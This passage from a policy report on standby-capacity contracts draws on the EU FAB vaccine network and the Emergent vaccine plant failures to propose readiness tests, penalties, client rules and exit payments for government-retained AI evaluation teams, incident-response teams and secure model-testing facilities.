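In June 2024, HaDEA signed four 12-month contracts worth €107.1 million for Pfizer, €26.3 million for Bilthoven, €17.6 million for the Spanish partnership and €9.0 million for Hipra, according to its *Contracts*. These add up to almost exactly €160 million, or about 49 cents a year for each dose reserved. The total matches the call for tenders, in which HaDEA (2022) described €160 million as the yearly budget. HaDEA's *Area of action 1* instead lists €160 million as the ceiling for a framework running until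 March 2031, which would be only €20 million a year.

EU FAB has two advantages over the American arrangement. The capacity is spread over several companies and three types of vaccine, so one contaminated plant would not disable all of it. Some suppliers, most obviously Pfizer, also make vaccines commercially, so their staff get the regular practice that Emergent's staff lacked.

It is less clear whether the network would work in a crisis. The Commission does not appear to have activated it or published the results of a production drill. The European Commission's *HERA work plan for 2025* (2025) said support for EU FAB would continue despite cuts to the health budget, but it is unclear whether the Commission replaced the annual contracts when they ran out in mid-2025. The contracts signed in 2024 committed money for only one year, although a Reuters report carried by Zawya said one supplier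 expected a reservation of four years, extendable to eight.

### Terms for AI safety suppliers

A contract with an AI safety supplier should define readiness so that the buyer can check it on any day it chooses. The table gives hypothetical terms for three kinds of supplier. An incident-response team investigates and contains the damage when an AI system causes harm or someone steals a model. A secure test facility is a guarded site with isolated computers, where evaluators can examine a model without risking its theft.

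| | Evaluation team | Incident-response team | Secure test facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced test | Twice a year: start on an unfamiliar model within two working days and find eight of ten planted faults within two weeks | Four times a year, sometimes at night: first expert online within an hour, whole team within a day | Twice a year: run a large model for 48 hours while hired attackers try to copy it |
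| Staff | 12 evaluators, at least nine with a real evaluation in the past year | Eight people on call, no more than two of them temporary | Two security-cleared operators on every shift |
| Computing | Reserved machines, which the team must use in the test | Isolated copies of the systems it may have to investigate | Enough to run the largest model the government needs to test |
| Upgrades | Revise its methods every three months | Learn each new system before an agency starts using it | Supplier pays the first £1m a year, government pays the rest or accepts a lower standard |
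| Other clients | Up to half of its working time | Allowed, but government calls come first | One client at a time, with all data wiped in between |

Someone outside the programme should choose the test dates, and the results should go straight to the official who approves the payments. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official whose office awarded Emergent's contract, told the subcommittee that nobody had informed him of the inspectors' findings beforehand.

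The right penalty depends on how often the buyer tests. Suppose the evaluation team could save £1 million a year by leaving posts empty. If it has a 50% chance of facing a test in any year, and a test exposes an understaffed team 80% of the time, its chance of being caught is 40%. The penalty would have to exceed £2.5 million to make understaffing unprofitable on average, and that might bankrupt the team. With two tests every year, the chance of being caught at least once is 96%, so a penalty of just over £1 million is enough. Small suppliers should therefore prefer frequent tests, even though they are a nuisance.

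A fully staffed team can also fail through bad luck. If this happens in 5% of tests, a team tested twice a year has almost a 10% chance of failing at least once that year. The buyer could offer a second test within a month and charge the penalty only if the team fails again. A fully staffed team would then pay the penalty about once in 200 years. An understaffed team might use the month to fill its empty posts, which is what the buyer wants.

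For smaller shortfalls, the buyer could reduce the fee in proportion, much as the health department first did with Emergent. A team with only nine of its 12 evaluators would lose a quarter of its retainer until it hired three more.

The contract needs a separate term for computing because a team with excellent staff may still lack machines. Many organisations will want extra computing time when a worrying model appears, and a cloud provider that promised only its "best efforts" may have none left. The team should reserve machines in advance, and the retainer should cover the cost.

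Tests can't replace regular work. The American vaccine sites had modern equipment but little practice, and evaluators could lose their skills even faster because AI models change quickly. A government that expects a quiet year could order two or three evaluations of older models to keep evaluators in practice. At £100,000 each, these would add at most 10% to the £3 million retainer.

### Other clients and dependence on one buyer

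Work for other clients can give the evaluation team practice and reduce the government's costs. Suppose the team can do ten evaluations a year and the government orders five. The team sells three more to companies for £500,000 each and has £1.2 million left after the extra costs. If it passes half of this on to the government, the retainer falls from £3 million to £2.4 million, and the team keeps £600,000 as profit or savings.

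The government then needs to be sure it can get the team back in an emergency. The contract should let the government interrupt the team's other work at, say, two days' notice, and the team should warn its other clients about this. Some clients will want a discount, since they are most likely to need the team when the government does. Under a similar rule, the American vaccine sites could make commercial products as long as they could return to pandemic vaccines when the department asked.

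Working for several clients brings its own risks. In Emergent's plant, one company's vaccine contaminated another's. An evaluator could similarly leak one developer's confidential methods to a rival, so it may need separate staff and computers for each client.

A team that developers pay may also hesitate to criticise those developers' models in a report to the government. A ban on working for developers would remove this conflict, but also most of the team's private customers. A more practical rule would require the team to disclose its clients, and a second team to check its work whenever it evaluates a client's model for the government.

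If a team works only for the government, officials could offer it a lower retainer at renewal, and it might accept because the alternative is to close. It may also be reluctant to report that an AI system a minister favours is unsafe. In the example with three company orders, the government pays £2.9 million of the team's £4.4 million income, about two thirds. If the government left, the team would have to shrink, but it would have £1.5 million of other business to rebuild from.

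The buyer also depends on the team. Skilled evaluators can often find jobs at AI companies, and some will start looking if they doubt that the government will renew the contract. If the government waits until the last week to decide, half the team could already be gone. It should decide at least six months before the contract ends, and governments that share a team should let their contracts expire in different years.

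### The risk that remains

A retainer protects a supplier from a shortage of orders only while the contract lasts. Suppose a company spends £6 million on a secure test facility that costs £1 million a year to run. The government agrees to pay £2.2 million a year for five years, which exactly covers the company's £11 million in costs over that period. Even if the government never sends a model to the facility, the company breaks even.

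If the government cancels after two years, the company will have received £4.4 million and spent £8 million. Unless it can find another tenant, it loses £3.6 million, however many tests the government ordered. If the company saw a 20% chance of this loss, it would need about £164,000 more each year to break even on average.

An exit payment would cover this loss. It could start at £6 million and fall by £1.2 million a year as the company recovers its construction costs. If the government withdrew after two years, it would owe £3.6 million. An ordinary American multi-year contract can include a similar cancellation charge. Alternatively, the government could prepay for the building and own it, so that the company risked only its running costs.

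An evaluation team has less to recover because it has no building, but it still needs time to find other work. If that takes six months, keeping its staff costs £1.5 million. With one month's notice, the government pays only £250,000 of this, so the team needs either a longer notice period or £1.25 million in savings.

Capacity payments may make cancellation more likely. A retainer looks wasteful in a quiet year, and a minister who needs to cut spending can point to a team that received £3.2 million for two evaluations. If the government pays per evaluation instead, a quiet year costs it little and attracts no attention. Spending on readiness is easiest to cut after several years without an emergency. In 2023 GAO reported that the programme meant to replace the American vaccine sites had no sustainable source of funding, less than three years after COVID-19 had shown why the country needed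 them.
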